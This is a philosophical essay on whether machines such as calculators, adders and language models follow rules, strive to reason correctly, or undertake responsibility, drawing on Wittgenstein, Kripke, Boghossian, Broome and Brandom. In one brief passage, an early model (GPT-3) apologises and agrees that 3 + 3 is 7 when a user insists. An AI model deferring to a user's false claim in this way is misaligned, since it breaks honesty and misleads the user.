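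It is less clear whether Wittgenstein thought a machine could ever do what the tiler does. Nyiri, in *Wittgenstein and the Problem of Machine Consciousness*, quotes him as writing that the sentence "A machine thinks" seems somehow nonsensical, as though we had asked whether the number 3 has a colour. *Robots and Rule-following* (2004) credits him as the first to argue that no machine could be intelligent without the appropriate history. Raleigh thinks he was open to the possibility that a machine could think if its words and actions were connected in the regular, intelligible way that ours are. A machine that measured the floor, ordered the tiles and checked its sum when they ran out would come much closer to meeting this condition than Cal does.

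### Machines that conform without following

Peter Hacker, a leading commentator on Wittgenstein, argues more firmly, in a 2007 work with the neuroscientist Maxwell Bennett, that computers no more follow rules than planets comply with laws. Engineers build computers to produce the results a person would get by following the rules correctly. But in his view, a being follows a rule only as part of a practice of citing the rule to justify what it does, using the rule to notice and correct mistakes, and explaining its actions when asked.

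Shanker (1987), in *Wittgenstein versus Turing on the nature of Church's thesis*, also denies that producing results in accordance with a rule amounts to following it. On this view, breaking calculation into tiny steps, as Turing did, doesn't show that a machine follows rules. A clerk who writes a 1 because that is the instruction in the table is following a rule, however little thought it takes, while the same step in a machine is only a physical event.

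The comparison with planets goes too far. Unlike a planet, a calculator can break down, and its owner can then return it. So a calculator has some relation to the rules of arithmetic that a planet doesn't have to the law of gravitation, even if only because of what people want from it. Hacker's account of what following a rule requires is more persuasive, at least about pocket calculators, which do none of the things it requires. But language models now produce justifications, corrections and explanations. To deny that they follow rules, Hacker would have to show that these aren't genuine.

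Floyd argues that Wittgenstein and Turing were learning from each other, although Shanker's title sets them in opposition. She says Wittgenstein first drafted sections 193 and 194 of the *Philosophical Investigations*, which compare rules with machines, after a discussion group with Turing and their friend Alister Watson in the summer of 1937. Other philosophers have read these sections as an attack on the idea that the mind works like a computer. Floyd thinks Wittgenstein accepted Turing's analysis of calculation as the work of human clerks, and only warned against misusing it. If we forget the clerks, the machine can seem to contain all its future steps already, and we credit it with requirements that come from what people do with rules.

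If Floyd is right, Turing's 1936 analysis gives Hauser no support, because it describes what people do when they calculate by rote and leaves open whether a device that copies their steps is also calculating. Ray Monk, Wittgenstein's biographer, was not convinced by Floyd's account.

Gandon (2019), in *Die Machine als Symbol ihrer Wirkungsweise*, doubts that these sections are mainly about computers. They mention a pin and socket, and a related passage mentions a crank and slider. Gandon traces the comparison to Franz Reuleaux, a nineteenth-century engineer who studied machines as a kind of geometry, assuming that their parts never bend. In a drawing, turning the crank has to move the slider, but a real crank may bend or melt. Gandon also quotes a remark from May 1930, years before the discussions with Turing, that a machine "has not committed itself to anything", and how it ought to work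 is our interpretation.

### Kripke and the adder that returns 44

Saul Kripke developed this contrast into an argument that no fact about a machine settles which function it computes. He started with a doubt about people. Kripke invented a function called "quus", which Sider describes in *Kripke on Wittgenstein*. It gives the same result as "plus" when both numbers are less than 57 and otherwise gives 5. Suppose a woman who has never added numbers as large as 57 is asked for 68 + 57 and says 125. Kripke asks what makes 125, rather than 5, the answer that fits what she has always meant by "plus". All her past sums fit both functions, just as 2, 4, 6, 8 fitted many rules in Brandom's argument, and she never gave herself an instruction about this sum. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke’s Wittgenstein* explains that Kripke presented this as Wittgenstein's argument as it had struck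 him.

In his 1982 book on Wittgenstein, Kripke rejected the idea that a machine solves the problem because its construction determines what it will do with sums nobody has tried. Feser (2012), in *Kripke contra computationalism*, reports that Kripke only hinted in the book at the consequences for theories of the mind as a computer program, and developed them in unpublished lectures. Buechner (2012), in *Not Even Computing Machines Can Follow Rules*, shows that these consequences follow from Kripke's argument that dispositions can't fix what a person means.

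We can see how the argument works with an 8-bit adder, a row of eight one-column circuits that accepts whole numbers from 0 to 255. If we enter 200 and 100, it puts out 44:

| | 256s | 128s | 64s | 32s | 16s | 8s | 4s | 2s | 1s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First number (200) | | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Second number (100) | | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Carry coming in | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
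| Digit put out | no circuit | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The 128s column carries a 1, but the adder has no ninth circuit to receive it, so it loses 256 from the total of 300 and gives 44. That answer is wrong in ordinary addition but right in addition modulo 256, which starts again at 0 after 255, much as five hours after ten o'clock is three o'clock. Programmers often want this kind of addition, for example in simple checksums that detect errors in a file.

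An adder with two 8-bit inputs and an 8-bit output accepts 65,536 different pairs of numbers. It gets 32,640 of them wrong, almost half, if its task is ordinary addition, but none wrong if its task is addition modulo 256. A physicist who knew every voltage in the adder could predict its output, but could not work out from the voltages which task it had. Researchers have traced how a language model adds two numbers, but even a complete trace would not show what the model ought to do.

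Kripke's first reason is that machines are finite. Addition covers infinitely many pairs of numbers, but the adder covers only 65,536. We can't fill the gap by saying that a bigger adder would give the right totals, because there is more than one way to make it bigger. It would give 300 with a working ninth circuit, but still 44 if the ninth circuit always put out 0. Nothing in the present adder makes one of these the proper way to extend it.

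Machines also break down. If the wire between the 64s and the 128s snaps, the adder outputs 172 for 200 + 100, and we say that it is broken. But an adder built without that wire on purpose would be working properly. We can't define the right output as the one the adder gives when it works properly, because we can't tell whether it works properly until we know what it is for. Wittgenstein made the same point about a pianola, as Raleigh explains. We can't define the notes that the holes in the roll mean as the ones the pianola plays when it is in good condition, because a pianola in good condition is one that plays the right notes.

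*Kripke on functionalism and automata* argues that the standard account of computing a function can avoid this circle. One could try to describe good condition in purely physical terms, such as a certain voltage, a range of temperatures and every wire in place. This determines what the adder does in that condition. But someone has to choose the condition, and an equally precise description of the adder with the snapped wire would make 172 correct.

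Finally, a program or circuit diagram has to be interpreted. If the diagram has a plus sign on it, the sign could stand for either kind of addition. The adder's voltages need interpreting too. Rescorla (2016), in *Church’s Thesis and the Conceptual Analysis of Computability*, points out that machines manipulate symbols, so we have to correlate the symbols with numbers before we can specify which function a machine computes. The same run of the adder can be any of the following:

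| How we interpret the voltages | Numbers put in | Number put out | Function | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High is 1, low is 0 | 200 and 100 | 44 | Addition | Wrong |
| High is 1, low is 0 | 200 and 100 | 44 | Addition modulo 256 | Right |
| The same, but patterns for 128 to 255 stand for −128 to −1 | −56 and 100 | 44 | Addition | Right |
| High is 0, low is 1 | 55 and 155 | 211 | Add the numbers, then add 1, modulo 256 | Right |

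When a program needs negative numbers, most computers use the interpretation that includes them, with the same circuit. The last interpretation is unusual, but nothing in the adder rules it out.

### Whether the function is the machine's own

In practice, we would settle what the adder is for by asking its designer. The answer 44 is a mistake if she built it for a shop till, but right if she built it for checksums. Two physically identical adders could therefore both output 44 and only one be mistaken, just as only one of two identical stones might be a paperweight. This means the adder has its function only through someone else's purposes. The norm applies to the designer, who should have added a ninth circuit, or to the shopkeeper, who shouldn't have used this adder for large bills.

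Kripke's doubt also applies to the designer. She has thought about only finitely many sums, and if nothing about her makes it true that she means plus, the adder can't get the function of adding from her. Appealing to a designer also can't explain how a human brain comes to have that function. Most scientists would say that a brain has no designer, and if God designed it, its function comes from its designer, as the adder's does.

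A history of selection can give something a function that nobody intended. Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise, but only pumping is their function, because it explains why animals with hearts survived. As Raleigh mentions, the philosopher Ruth Millikan offered a theory of this kind as an answer to Wittgenstein's problem about rules. On this theory, a machine could have an original function, one that doesn't depend on what anyone now wants from it. Suppose a program generates thousands of random circuits, keeps those that do best on a set of test sums, varies them and repeats the process. The winning circuit might have the function of adding even if nobody understood how it worked. Wittgenstein's accidental machine would have no function, because it has no history of selection.

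However, people chose the test sums and decided which answers were right, so the norm still seems partly theirs. The history is also finite. If all the test sums came to 255 or less, circuits for ordinary addition and for addition modulo 256 would have scored equally well, and nothing in the history would make 44 right or wrong. Millikan's defenders could say that selection favours a mechanism rather than a list of answers, and that the mechanism here is to carry a 1 whenever a column is full. But an eight-column circuit has no column to receive the last carry, and it survived selection anyway.

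The same doubt arises about brains. Natural selection may have favoured ancestors who could keep track of small numbers of animals, but it can't have favoured addition over a function that differs from it only above a million. A person's schooling is also finite.

We could instead say that a machine computes whatever function gives the simplest description of its behaviour. The machine then needs neither a designer nor a history. "Addition" is simpler than "addition modulo 256", but it mispredicts the adder's output for almost half of all pairs of inputs. The simplest accurate description is therefore addition modulo 256, and by this standard the adder makes no errors, even when it is used in a shop till. If we allow a little inaccuracy, we can count rare slips as errors, which is an advantage, but systematic faults would still never count as mistakes.

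Kripke objected that we can use simplicity to choose between hypotheses about a fact, but not to work out what the fact is, and his question was whether there is any such fact. Also, a description, like a law of nature, is not by itself a norm. If we treat the simplest description of the adder as a standard the adder has to meet, we supply the norm.

*A new problem for naturalizing logico-mathematical knowledge?* (2026) argues, building on Kripke, that no physical thing can follow a logical or mathematical rule in virtue of its physical properties alone. If so, we may have to conclude that there is more to people than their physical properties, that their shared practices settle which rules they follow, or that meaning "plus" is a basic state that we can't explain in other terms. On all three answers, the brain's physical properties no more settle which rule it follows than the adder's do.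 Hauser could fairly point out that we can't use Kripke's argument against calculators and ignore it for brains.

But we have other evidence about people. Suppose a man has dropped every carry since school, so that the simplest description of his behaviour is that he performs some other operation perfectly. When a teacher shows him how to carry, he may say that he was trying to add all along, accept that his old totals were wrong and correct them. This gives us a reason to treat addition as the man's own standard, which we don't have for the adder in the till. It doesn't refute Kripke, who could still ask what the man means by "add".

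## Striving to reason correctly

The man who had dropped every carry showed that he cared whether he was adding correctly when he accepted that his old totals were wrong. Someone can follow a rule without caring in this way. In *Comments on Boghossian*, Broome (2012) describes the childish game of walking along a pavement without stepping on the lines. The player shortens her pace when she sees a line coming, and if she treads on one, it seems wrong to her. Yet she may think there is no reason to avoid the lines, and may even tell herself off for playing.

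A clerk can follow the rules of arithmetic without trying to get the right total. Suppose he adds up the bill for two lunches, gets £4,300 and writes it down because he got it by following the rule. A clerk who wanted the right total would look for a missing decimal point. Both clerks follow the rule for addition, and both may have applied it perfectly to the figures they had.

### Trying to get things right

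Gilbert Ryle thought that people show this kind of care in how they act. In a passage from *The Concept of Mind* (1949), quoted in Lo Presti's *Norms in Social Interaction* (2015), Ryle says that a boxer, a surgeon, a poet and a salesman each apply special criteria because "they are trying to get things right". We judge how clever a boxer is by how he fights, whether or not he planned his moves. Similarly, people show that they can reason by constructing valid arguments and detecting fallacies, not by reciting logicians' formulas.

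If Ryle is right, a machine doesn't need to recite its rules to itself to reason well, but being able to state modus ponens doesn't show that a language model can reason. Ryle also contrasted habit with intelligent practice. A mountaineer crossing icy rocks in the dark tests her footholds, is ready for a slip and learns from each step, while a pocket calculator does its ten-thousandth sum exactly as it did its first.

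In *The Common Mind*, Philip Pettit holds that a creature thinks only if it intentionally tries to make its beliefs meet a standard, such as being true or being consistent with one another. For this it needs beliefs about what it might believe, for instance that one claim contradicts another, and a desire to get the matter right. A minimal agent like the bottle robot has mostly accurate representations, but it does nothing in order to make them accurate. A woman who can't remember whether she locked the door, and goes back over the evening to settle it, is thinking in this sense. The robot that rescans in dim light isn't thinking if it is only following a routine that its engineer added because *she* wanted accurate scans.

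This makes thinking something we do on purpose. It is hard to say what the effort in inference consists of, even though inference should be the clearest case of deliberate thinking.

### Boghossian's taking condition

In *What is inference?*, Boghossian (2012) gives the example of a woman who wakes up and recalls that it rained last night. She knows that if it rained, the streets are wet, so she concludes that they are wet and chooses her shoes accordingly. The inference is quick and nearly automatic, but it is still something she does.

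One belief can cause another without any inference. Boghossian (2019), in *Inference, Agency, and Responsibility*, imagines a depressive who, whenever he thinks "I am having so much fun", goes on to think that there is so much suffering in the world. The content of his first thought brings on the second, but he doesn't infer the second from the first, so responding to content isn't enough for inference. The first thought's failure to support the second can't be what rules out inference, because people who reason badly also infer things from premises that don't support them.

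Boghossian's solution is the taking condition. To infer a conclusion, a thinker must take the premises to support it and draw it for that reason. The woman takes the rain to support her conclusion that the streets are wet. The depressive doesn't take his fun to support anything about suffering, so he has only associated two thoughts.

The condition also explains why some inferences seem impossible. Fermat's Last Theorem follows from the Peano axioms, the basic assumptions of arithmetic, but only by a very long proof. If someone claimed to infer the theorem directly from the axioms without knowing the proof, we would not be convinced that he had inferred it. According to Boghossian, this is because no ordinary person could take the axioms alone to support the theorem. But we could wire a creature to make any transition we like, including one from the axioms to the theorem in a single step,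 because nobody has to approve of a wired-in transition before it happens.

By this standard a pocket calculator infers nothing, since its circuits would carry out a bad transition as readily as a good one. Language models are harder to assess. When people write "so" or "therefore", Boghossian regards it as a sign that they take one thing to support another. Models write these words too, but they learned them from text written by people. Boghossian also says that taking need not feel like anything, so we can't rule it out in a model merely because the model feels nothing. He compares taking to the rules for using a phone, which still guide us after we stop thinking about them.

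He believes in such unfelt states mainly because we hold people responsible for how they reason, but not for which ideas they happen to associate. This doesn't help with a machine, because we would have to know whether the machine was responsible for its reasoning before we could conclude that it took one thing to support another.

Mark Richard, whom Boghossian quotes, thinks people can be responsible for inferences they don't perform, just as a vice-president for quality control is responsible for widgets that other people assemble. On his view, much of our reasoning may happen without our doing it, and we are responsible for its results because we can check and reject them. An engineer could build something similar by adding a program that reviews another program's conclusions. Boghossian replies that Richard has shown only that we are responsible for the beliefs we keep, not for the reasoning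 that led to them. He adds that checking a belief takes more reasoning. If he is right, adding a reviewer to a machine leaves open whether the reviewer itself takes its premises to support its verdicts.

### Achilles and the Tortoise

The obvious way to explain taking is as a further belief, namely that the premises support the conclusion. Lewis Carroll's *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, a dialogue from 1895, shows what goes wrong. Achilles wants the Tortoise to accept a conclusion from Euclid:

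- A: Things that are equal to the same thing are equal to each other.
- B: Two sides of this triangle are equal to the same thing.
- Z: The two sides are equal to each other.

The Tortoise accepts A and B, but not that Z must be true if they are. Achilles asks him to grant this too, and writes it down as C. The Tortoise grants C, but still doesn't accept that Z must be true if A, B and C are, so Achilles writes that down as D. When the narrator returns some months later, the notebook is nearly full, the Tortoise has counted a thousand and one steps, and there are several million to come.

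The woman with the wet streets would be in the same position if taking her beliefs to support her conclusion were another belief. She would have three beliefs instead of two, and would still have to get from them to the conclusion. If that step were an inference, she would have to take the three beliefs to support the conclusion, which would add a fourth. The same would happen with each new belief, so she would never reach the conclusion.

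A programmer would run into this problem if she stored the sentences "it rained" and "if it rained, the streets are wet" in a computer and expected it to output "the streets are wet." Storing more conditionals wouldn't help. She needs a procedure that writes down the conclusion whenever it finds two sentences of this form, and that procedure can't be another stored sentence. Once it is running, the computer produces the conclusion without a regress, but Boghossian wouldn't count this as inference. A defender of the taking condition has to find something that is neither another premise nor a merely wired-in step.

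Wright (2012) argues that we should drop the condition and compares inference with rational action. The comparison is attractive because people put up umbrellas when it rains without first forming a belief about whether rain justifies doing so. Smithies, in *Inference Without the Taking Condition*, argues that the condition can't account for all the knowledge we think we get by inference, and that we don't need it to understand what inference is. Without it, however, we would need another way to distinguish the woman from the depressive and from the computer.

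### Broome on what seems right

Broome keeps the idea that reasoners follow rules, but he explains it with dispositions instead of further beliefs. On his account, following a rule means acting on a disposition both to behave in a certain way and to have that behaviour seem right relative to the rule. When this disposition leads someone to believe a conclusion, we can count her as implicitly taking the premises to support it. She needs no separate thought about support, so Carroll's regress doesn't start.

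When an answer seems right to someone, she recognises that she might be mistaken, but she need not have any particular feeling. Someone who has learned her multiplication tables answers "54" when asked for nine sixes. She can check this by taking 6 from 60, and if she got something else, 54 would no longer seem right to her. Even if she never checks, she is disposed to give up her answer if a check goes against it. Someone who picks a number at random has no such disposition, because there is nothing to check.

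It is easy to give a machine a disposition like this. A program could multiply 9 by 6, mark the answer "right", and remove the mark if subtracting 6 from 60 gave a different result. Broome says that the attitude of seeming right either consists in a complex disposition or shows itself in one, but he doesn't say which. If the attitude consists in the disposition, the answer may well seem right to the program. If the disposition only reveals an attitude that people have, a program could have the disposition without the attitude, just as a robot can frown without doubting.

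Broome also cautiously suggests that an answer is right relative to a rule when the person has a settled disposition for it to seem right, so that it would generally go on seeming right if she checked it several times. By this definition, a wrong answer could count as right if every check repeated the error. The 8-bit adder from the shop till gave 44 for 200 + 100. Suppose we add a routine that checks each answer by subtracting one of the numbers, using the same eight columns. Taking 100 from 44 gives −56, but the columns start again from 255 after they pass 0, so they show 200 and the check succeeds every time.

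By Broome's definition, 44 is then right relative to the adder's rule, addition modulo 256. Broome can accept this, because he defines only what it is to follow one's rule correctly, not whether the rule is good. But the man who dropped his carries is a problem for the definition. Before he met the teacher, he might have checked his totals many times and always found them right, because he dropped the carries in the checks as well. The definition implies that those totals were right by his own rule. But if he was trying to add all along, he was striving to meet a standard, and his checks could not yet show him that he was failing to meet it. Broome's account of reasoning doesn't depend on the definition, but striving seems to need something that the dispositions he describes don't supply.

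### McHugh and Way on the aim of reasoning

McHugh and Way, in *What is Reasoning?*, agree that reasoning probably involves following rules, but think it also requires an aim, because one can follow a rule for changing one's beliefs without reasoning. Broome had held that someone would be reasoning even if she followed an odd rule that took her from believing that it is raining, and that if it is raining the snow will melt, to believing that she hears trumpets. McHugh and Way reply that she could follow this rule while knowing that the weather has nothing to do with trumpets. Similarly, someone who is terrified of spiders might manage his fear, without reasoning about spiders, by following the rule of dropping any thought that leads to the conclusion that one is nearby.

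McHugh and Way think that reasoning aims at getting things right, which for beliefs means getting true ones. They compare two ways an activity can have an aim. The aim of chess is checkmate, but people can play without trying to win. House-building aims at shelter, and someone whose work wasn't guided by that aim wouldn't be building a house. They think reasoning is like house-building. This also explains how bad reasoning can still be reasoning, since a builder with poor judgement is still trying to provide shelter.

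If we had to reason about how to achieve the aim, Carroll's regress would return. McHugh and Way therefore say that the aim guides us through our dispositions. Suppose a man believes that if Jane had a beer, there are none left. He also believes that there are none left, and he concludes that Jane had a beer. When someone shows him that this is a fallacy, because Jeremy may have drunk the last one, he stops reasoning that way, at least while he bears it in mind. People also stop relying on testimony when they know that the speaker is a liar, and when a valid argument has an incredible conclusion, they often give up a premise instead of accepting it. We find it hard to make sense of someone who sees that a form of argument is fallacious and keeps reasoning with it.

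A theorem-proving program that applies a fixed list of rules fails this test. If its programmer enters a fallacious rule by mistake, the program will keep using it even after deriving that 0 equals 1. A program that recorded which rules had led to false results and stopped using them would do better. It would still need beliefs for the aim to apply to, and Davidson would deny that it has any. McHugh and Way also say explicitly that they are describing only conscious reasoning. But none of the dispositions they list requires consciousness, so they leave open whether an unconscious machine with all of those dispositions would lack the aim itself or only something else that people have when they pursue it.

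They use the aim to explain why it is incoherent to say "it rained, so the streets are wet, but the rain is no evidence that they are". Someone who said this would be using a means she admits is unreliable. Hlobil (2018), in *Goodness-Fixing Isn't Good Enough*, finds this explanation unsatisfying. One reason to share his doubt is that it is often sensible to use an unreliable means, such as buying a raffle ticket to win a prize, whereas the speaker here seems to contradict herself. Boghossian can say that she does contradict herself, since she takes the rain to support her conclusion and then denies that it does.

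### Three devices that correct themselves

Engineers have long built machines that correct errors, and it helps to ask what exactly they correct.

A thermostat set to 20 degrees corrects the temperature of a room by turning on the heating when it falls to 19. If the thermostat's sensor reads two degrees too high, it will keep the room at 18 and will not detect the error.

A program can use a checksum to detect errors in its own memory. Suppose it stores the numbers 200 and 100 along with their sum modulo 256, which is 44. Later a stray voltage changes the 200 to 201. When the program adds the numbers again it gets 45, so it discards them and fetches a fresh copy. It would miss the damage if the 100 had also changed to 99, because the sum would still be 44. It would also miss any mistake present from the start. If someone had stored 105621 as the answer to Turing's sum, the program would preserve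 that wrong answer.

A solver that can change its method goes further. Suppose it has to solve *x*³ − 2*x* + 2 = 0. It starts with Newton's method, which uses the slope of the curve at one guess to find the next. Starting from 0, the next guess is 1, and the one after that is 0 again, so the method would repeat these two guesses forever. After twenty steps without progress, the solver abandons this method. It calculates that the expression is −2 when *x* is −2 and 3 when *x* is −1, so a solution must lie between them. It then repeatedly halves the interval containing the solution and soon reaches about −1.769.

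| | What it corrects | Standard | What it can't question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | The room's temperature | The setting on the dial | Whether 20 degrees is a good temperature |
| Checksum program | Changes in stored data | The stored checksum | Whether the original data were true |
| Solver | Its answer and its method | How close the expression is to zero | Whether this is the right equation, or how close is close enough |

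Of the three, the solver most resembles a person who strives. *Teleology, Intentionality and Acting for Reasons* distinguishes agents such as wasps, which merely act towards a goal, from agents that respond flexibly to new conditions and correct their mistakes as mistakes. The solver gives up a method because it fails, but, as with Newman's chess program, its programmer chose in advance both the test for failure and the change that follows. It would treat a miscopied equation like any other, whereas an engineer who got −1.769 for the length of a shelf would recheck the equation.

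We shouldn't demand that a machine be able to question every standard, because people can't do that either. The engineer questions the equation because she wants a shelf that fits. If she asked whether shelves should fit, she would have to appeal to something else she cared about. She may never have questioned addition at all. A programmer could let the solver choose its precision to suit a further purpose, such as cutting wood to the nearest millimetre. The solver could then revise one of its standards in light of another. Systems can therefore question their standards to different degrees, and the solver as described doesn't question any of them.

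### Fleig-Goldstein's test for commitment

Fleig-Goldstein (2026), in *Meta-Reflective Capacities, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI*, uses this kind of flexibility as a test of commitment. He argues that a system is committed to a norm if and only if it keeps performing as well as its resources allow by changing its strategy when its internal limits change, a capacity he calls meta-reflection. One advantage is that the test doesn't require first finding beliefs inside the machine, which he thinks will remain infeasible for the foreseeable future.

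An experimenter chooses a goal, such as winning at chess, and finds out what limits the system. A limit is any physical fact about the system that makes the goal harder to reach, such as a small memory, hunger, or misleading text in a language model's prompt. The experimenter then changes a limit and checks whether the system still does as well as any system with the new limits could. A chess program that uses the best rule of thumb for looking five moves ahead fails this test if it keeps the rule when it can look fifty moves ahead. A laptop that switches to a lower-power mode when its battery runs low shows meta-reflection.

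Commitment comes in degrees on this view. One vegan eats meat when she is very hungry and can get nothing else, another gives in only when starving on a desert island, and a third would rather die. All three are committed to some extent. Fleig-Goldstein calls one person more committed than another only if everything that would make the first give in would also make the second give in, and some other things would make only the second give in. He therefore has no general answer about whether someone who eats meat only out of politeness is more committed than someone who eats it only when a restaurant serves nothing else.

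The test can also distinguish between people who behave alike. Suppose two castaways both eat meat to survive, but one thinks it wrong and the other thinks that veganism doesn't apply in emergencies. Training in self-control might stop the first from eating meat, but it wouldn't change what the second does, because she isn't failing by her own standard. Similarly, two pupils might both stop checking their sums late at night. If only one starts checking again after a rest, tiredness probably stopped that pupil, while the other may think that homework isn't worth checking.

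Fleig-Goldstein compares two early language models, GPT-3 and GPT-4. When a user told GPT-3 that 3 + 3 was 7, it might apologise and agree. GPT-4 stuck to 6, and he credits it with a limited but genuine commitment to norms of reasoning. By contrast, many image generators drew an elephant when asked for a room without one, then apologised and drew another when the user complained. Fleig-Goldstein thinks a single mistake doesn't show a lack of commitment, but repeating it after every correction shows that any commitment they have is severely limited.

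#### Whether the capacity is enough

Fleig-Goldstein argues that the capacity is sufficient for commitment because being committed means doing one's best whatever the circumstances. A system does this if it keeps going when things get harder and uses new opportunities when they get easier.

Many simple systems strive to some extent, in that they change how they pursue a goal when something gets in the way. Database programs commonly sort a list in memory if it fits, and switch to a slower method that uses the disk if it doesn't. On this view, such a program would be committed to putting lists in order. Fleig-Goldstein accepts such consequences. If a smart toaster could toast bread when unplugged, fetch bread when it had none and order more when the bin was empty, he would say it was committed to toasting. He allows that even a stream, which flows downhill around obstacles, might have a very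 weak commitment to reaching lower ground. He sees no sharp line in nature between these things and us.

This is consistent, but it changes what Fleig-Goldstein originally meant by commitment. He quotes the philosopher Akeel Bilgrami, who holds that a committed person must be prepared to criticise herself, or accept criticism from others, when she falls short. Nobody could criticise a stream for taking a poor route, and giving a sorting program two methods instead of one doesn't open it to criticism either. In reply to a related objection about apologies, Fleig-Goldstein says that actions count for more than words, and that recognising an error as an error requires meta-reflection. This is a reason to think that self-criticism requires meta-reflection, but not that meta-reflection is enough for it.

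The example of GPT-4 is also weaker than he suggests. He says the model gave up its general strategy of deferring to users and put truth first. But a pocket calculator also keeps giving 6 whatever anyone tells it, and GPT-4 might have done so only because its training had made "3 + 3 = 6" very hard to override. Objecting to a right answer, as one might with the robot that withdraws its totals, shows only whether a machine defers to people. To find out whether it is merely stubborn, we would also have to correct its wrong answers.

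Perfect systems raise another difficulty. Fleig-Goldstein says that a perfect disposition to follow the rules in all contexts would amount to an unlimited capacity for meta-reflection, and so to an absolute commitment. If so, a calculator that gave correct sums despite any possible interference would be absolutely committed to arithmetic. He could reply that the calculator would have to keep changing its strategy to withstand so much interference. But it might do this the way a self-sealing tyre closes a puncture, without assessing any answers.

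#### Whether the capacity is required

In the other direction, Fleig-Goldstein argues that something that gives up as soon as a task gets hard has at most a flimsy aspiration. This is plausible when people give up because they don't care enough. But people also fail to adapt because they can't think of anything better. Suppose an exhausted accountant adds the same column five times and gets five different totals. She is close to tears, and it doesn't occur to her to split the column into shorter ones, which would solve the problem. She isn't doing as well as her resources allow, yet she is clearly striving.

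Fleig-Goldstein would say that tiredness is a bound on her commitment, and that she would adapt under other conditions. This saves the claim, since he requires a committed system to adapt only to *some* changes in its limits. But the toaster and the sorting program also meet this weak requirement. If he required adaptation to every change, he would exclude them, along with every human reasoner, because anyone who is tired or drunk enough will make mistakes in arithmetic. He does think many people have absolute moral commitments, such as never to harm a child, but refraining from an act takes much less ability than adding correctly.

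Fleig-Goldstein's solution is to ask whether a commitment is strong enough for us to hold the system responsible, and that depends on which limits we excuse. We excuse a driver who misses a speed sign because another car is overtaking dangerously, fine him if he missed it because he was upset about work, and take away his licence if he missed it because he was drunk for the third time. Fleig-Goldstein admits that we would have to draw such lines again for machines, whose limits are unlike ours. We could learn a great deal from his experiments about how a machine fails, but we would still have to judge which failures to excuse and what we may demand of it.

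### Training and upbringing

Training reduces a model's errors, but that doesn't mean the model is striving to reason correctly. A separate program compares the model's output with the right answer and then adjusts the model's numbers. Similarly, when a piano tuner tightens a string, only the tuner is trying to bring the piano closer to the right pitch.

Two networks could be trained to add equally well. One produces a total in a single step and never checks it. The other produces a total, tries the sum in a different order and changes its answer if the totals differ. Only the second does anything that looks like striving. To find out whether a trained system strives, we therefore have to look at what it does after training, not at how far its error rate fell. The piano example shows only that something can improve without making an effort. It doesn't support the stronger view, held by some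 philosophers, that a system built to optimise can't be bound by norms at all.

A natural reply is that people's striving also came from outside. Natural selection shaped our brains, and parents and teachers rewarded us for getting things right long before we cared about it. Fleig-Goldstein makes a similar point about dogs and language models. A dog that learned through rewards and punishments to leave the food on the table still shows some commitment if it keeps resisting when the temptation grows. He also thinks training a model to please people can give it more than a habit of agreeing, because someone who wants to please people can't simply agree with everything they say.

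Pettit (2015), in *The Birth of Ethics*, describes how creatures could come to hold themselves to standards without anyone intending it. He imagines a society, Erewhon, where people use language only to report things, such as whether the blackberries on the hill are ripe. Each person needs the others to rely on her. Pettit argues that this need would lead them to avow beliefs and make pledges, and eventually to hold one another responsible for living up to shared standards. They couldn't have agreed to do this at the start, because they had no concept of a standard. Pettit doesn't claim that it actually happened this way. His subject is ethics, but careful reasoning might arise under the same pressure, since people would soon stop relying on someone whose reports contradicted one another.

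Training alters a model's numbers directly, whereas the people of Erewhon change because of what they want and understand. This makes training different from growing up among other people, but not from evolution, which altered our ancestors' brains regardless of what they wanted or understood. If evolution could produce creatures that try to get things right, the fact that an outside process shaped a machine can't show that the machine doesn't try.

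Training a model by correcting its answers does not settle whether the model strives to reason correctly. A teacher marks a pupil's sums so that the pupil will eventually not need the marking, and we find out whether this has worked when the pupil adds up her own savings at home and rechecks a total that looks too large. We can look for the same behavior in a language model after its training has finished. If the model stops at a carry in its reasoning trace, reworks the column and changes the total, no training program is making the correction. How reliably trained models correct themselves has to be measured.

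## The argument that calculators undertake no responsibility

An accountant who signs off a wrong total can blame her faulty calculator, and her client may even accept that, but he won't ask the calculator for its side of the story. He probably wouldn't ask a better machine either, even one that rechecked its sums and changed its method when it failed. Some philosophers conclude that norms of reasoning bind the accountant but not her machine. One can set out their argument like this:

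1. A norm of reasoning binds a thinker only if the thinker is answerable for its judgments.
2. A thinker becomes answerable for a judgment only by undertaking a commitment to it.
3. A calculator undertakes no commitments.
4. So norms of reasoning do not bind a calculator.

People who argue this way usually add that the norms bind the calculator's makers and users instead. That doesn't follow from the premises, but it is true whenever those people have undertaken responsibility. The manufacturer did so by selling the device as a calculator, and the accountant by signing. But if an animal walks over Wittgenstein's accidental machine and the machine shows a wrong product, nobody has undertaken responsibility, so nobody has to answer for the mistake.

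### Judging as taking responsibility

The first two premises come from Robert Brandom's reading of Kant. In *Kantian Lessons about Mind, Meaning, and Rationality* (2006), Brandom argues that Kant's deepest idea was to distinguish creatures with minds by what they are responsible for rather than by what they are made of. A woman who judges that a coin is copper is responsible for her judgment, and part of that responsibility is having reasons for it. Kant also held that we are responsible only to an authority we acknowledge. The woman owes the bank its monthly payment because she signed for the loan, but she doesn't owe a robber her purse, even if he can force her to hand it over.

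Brandom argues that people who bind themselves can't let themselves off at will, because they don't choose what their claims commit them to. The woman decides whether to call the coin copper, but once she has, she is committed to its melting at 1084°C and not at 1083°C, even if she has never heard of either figure. She may not go on to call it an electrical insulator. This would also explain how the norm of consistency can bind someone who never agreed to be consistent, since every claim she makes rules out others.

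Brandom thinks Kant never properly explained where the content of a concept like "copper" comes from. He finds a better account in Hegel, who held that responsibility is a social status. In *Some Pragmatist Themes in Hegel's Idealism*, Brandom (1999) compares this status with being a good chess player. I can decide whom to count as good. If I include everyone who can play a legal game, they will probably count me as good too, and if I include only grandmasters, they probably won't. I can't decide what they think of me in either case. Likewise, on this view, someone can make commitments only if she recognises others as entitled to hold her to them and they recognise her as able to make them.

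Whether an agreement binds someone can depend on other people, as the law on coming of age shows. Suppose a young man signs one loan agreement the day before he legally becomes an adult and another the day after. Only the second binds him, but Brandom points out that an observer who knew everything that went on in his body and mind might find no difference between the two occasions. If being bound by norms of reasoning is a status of this kind, inspecting a machine's circuits could not settle whether the machine has that status.

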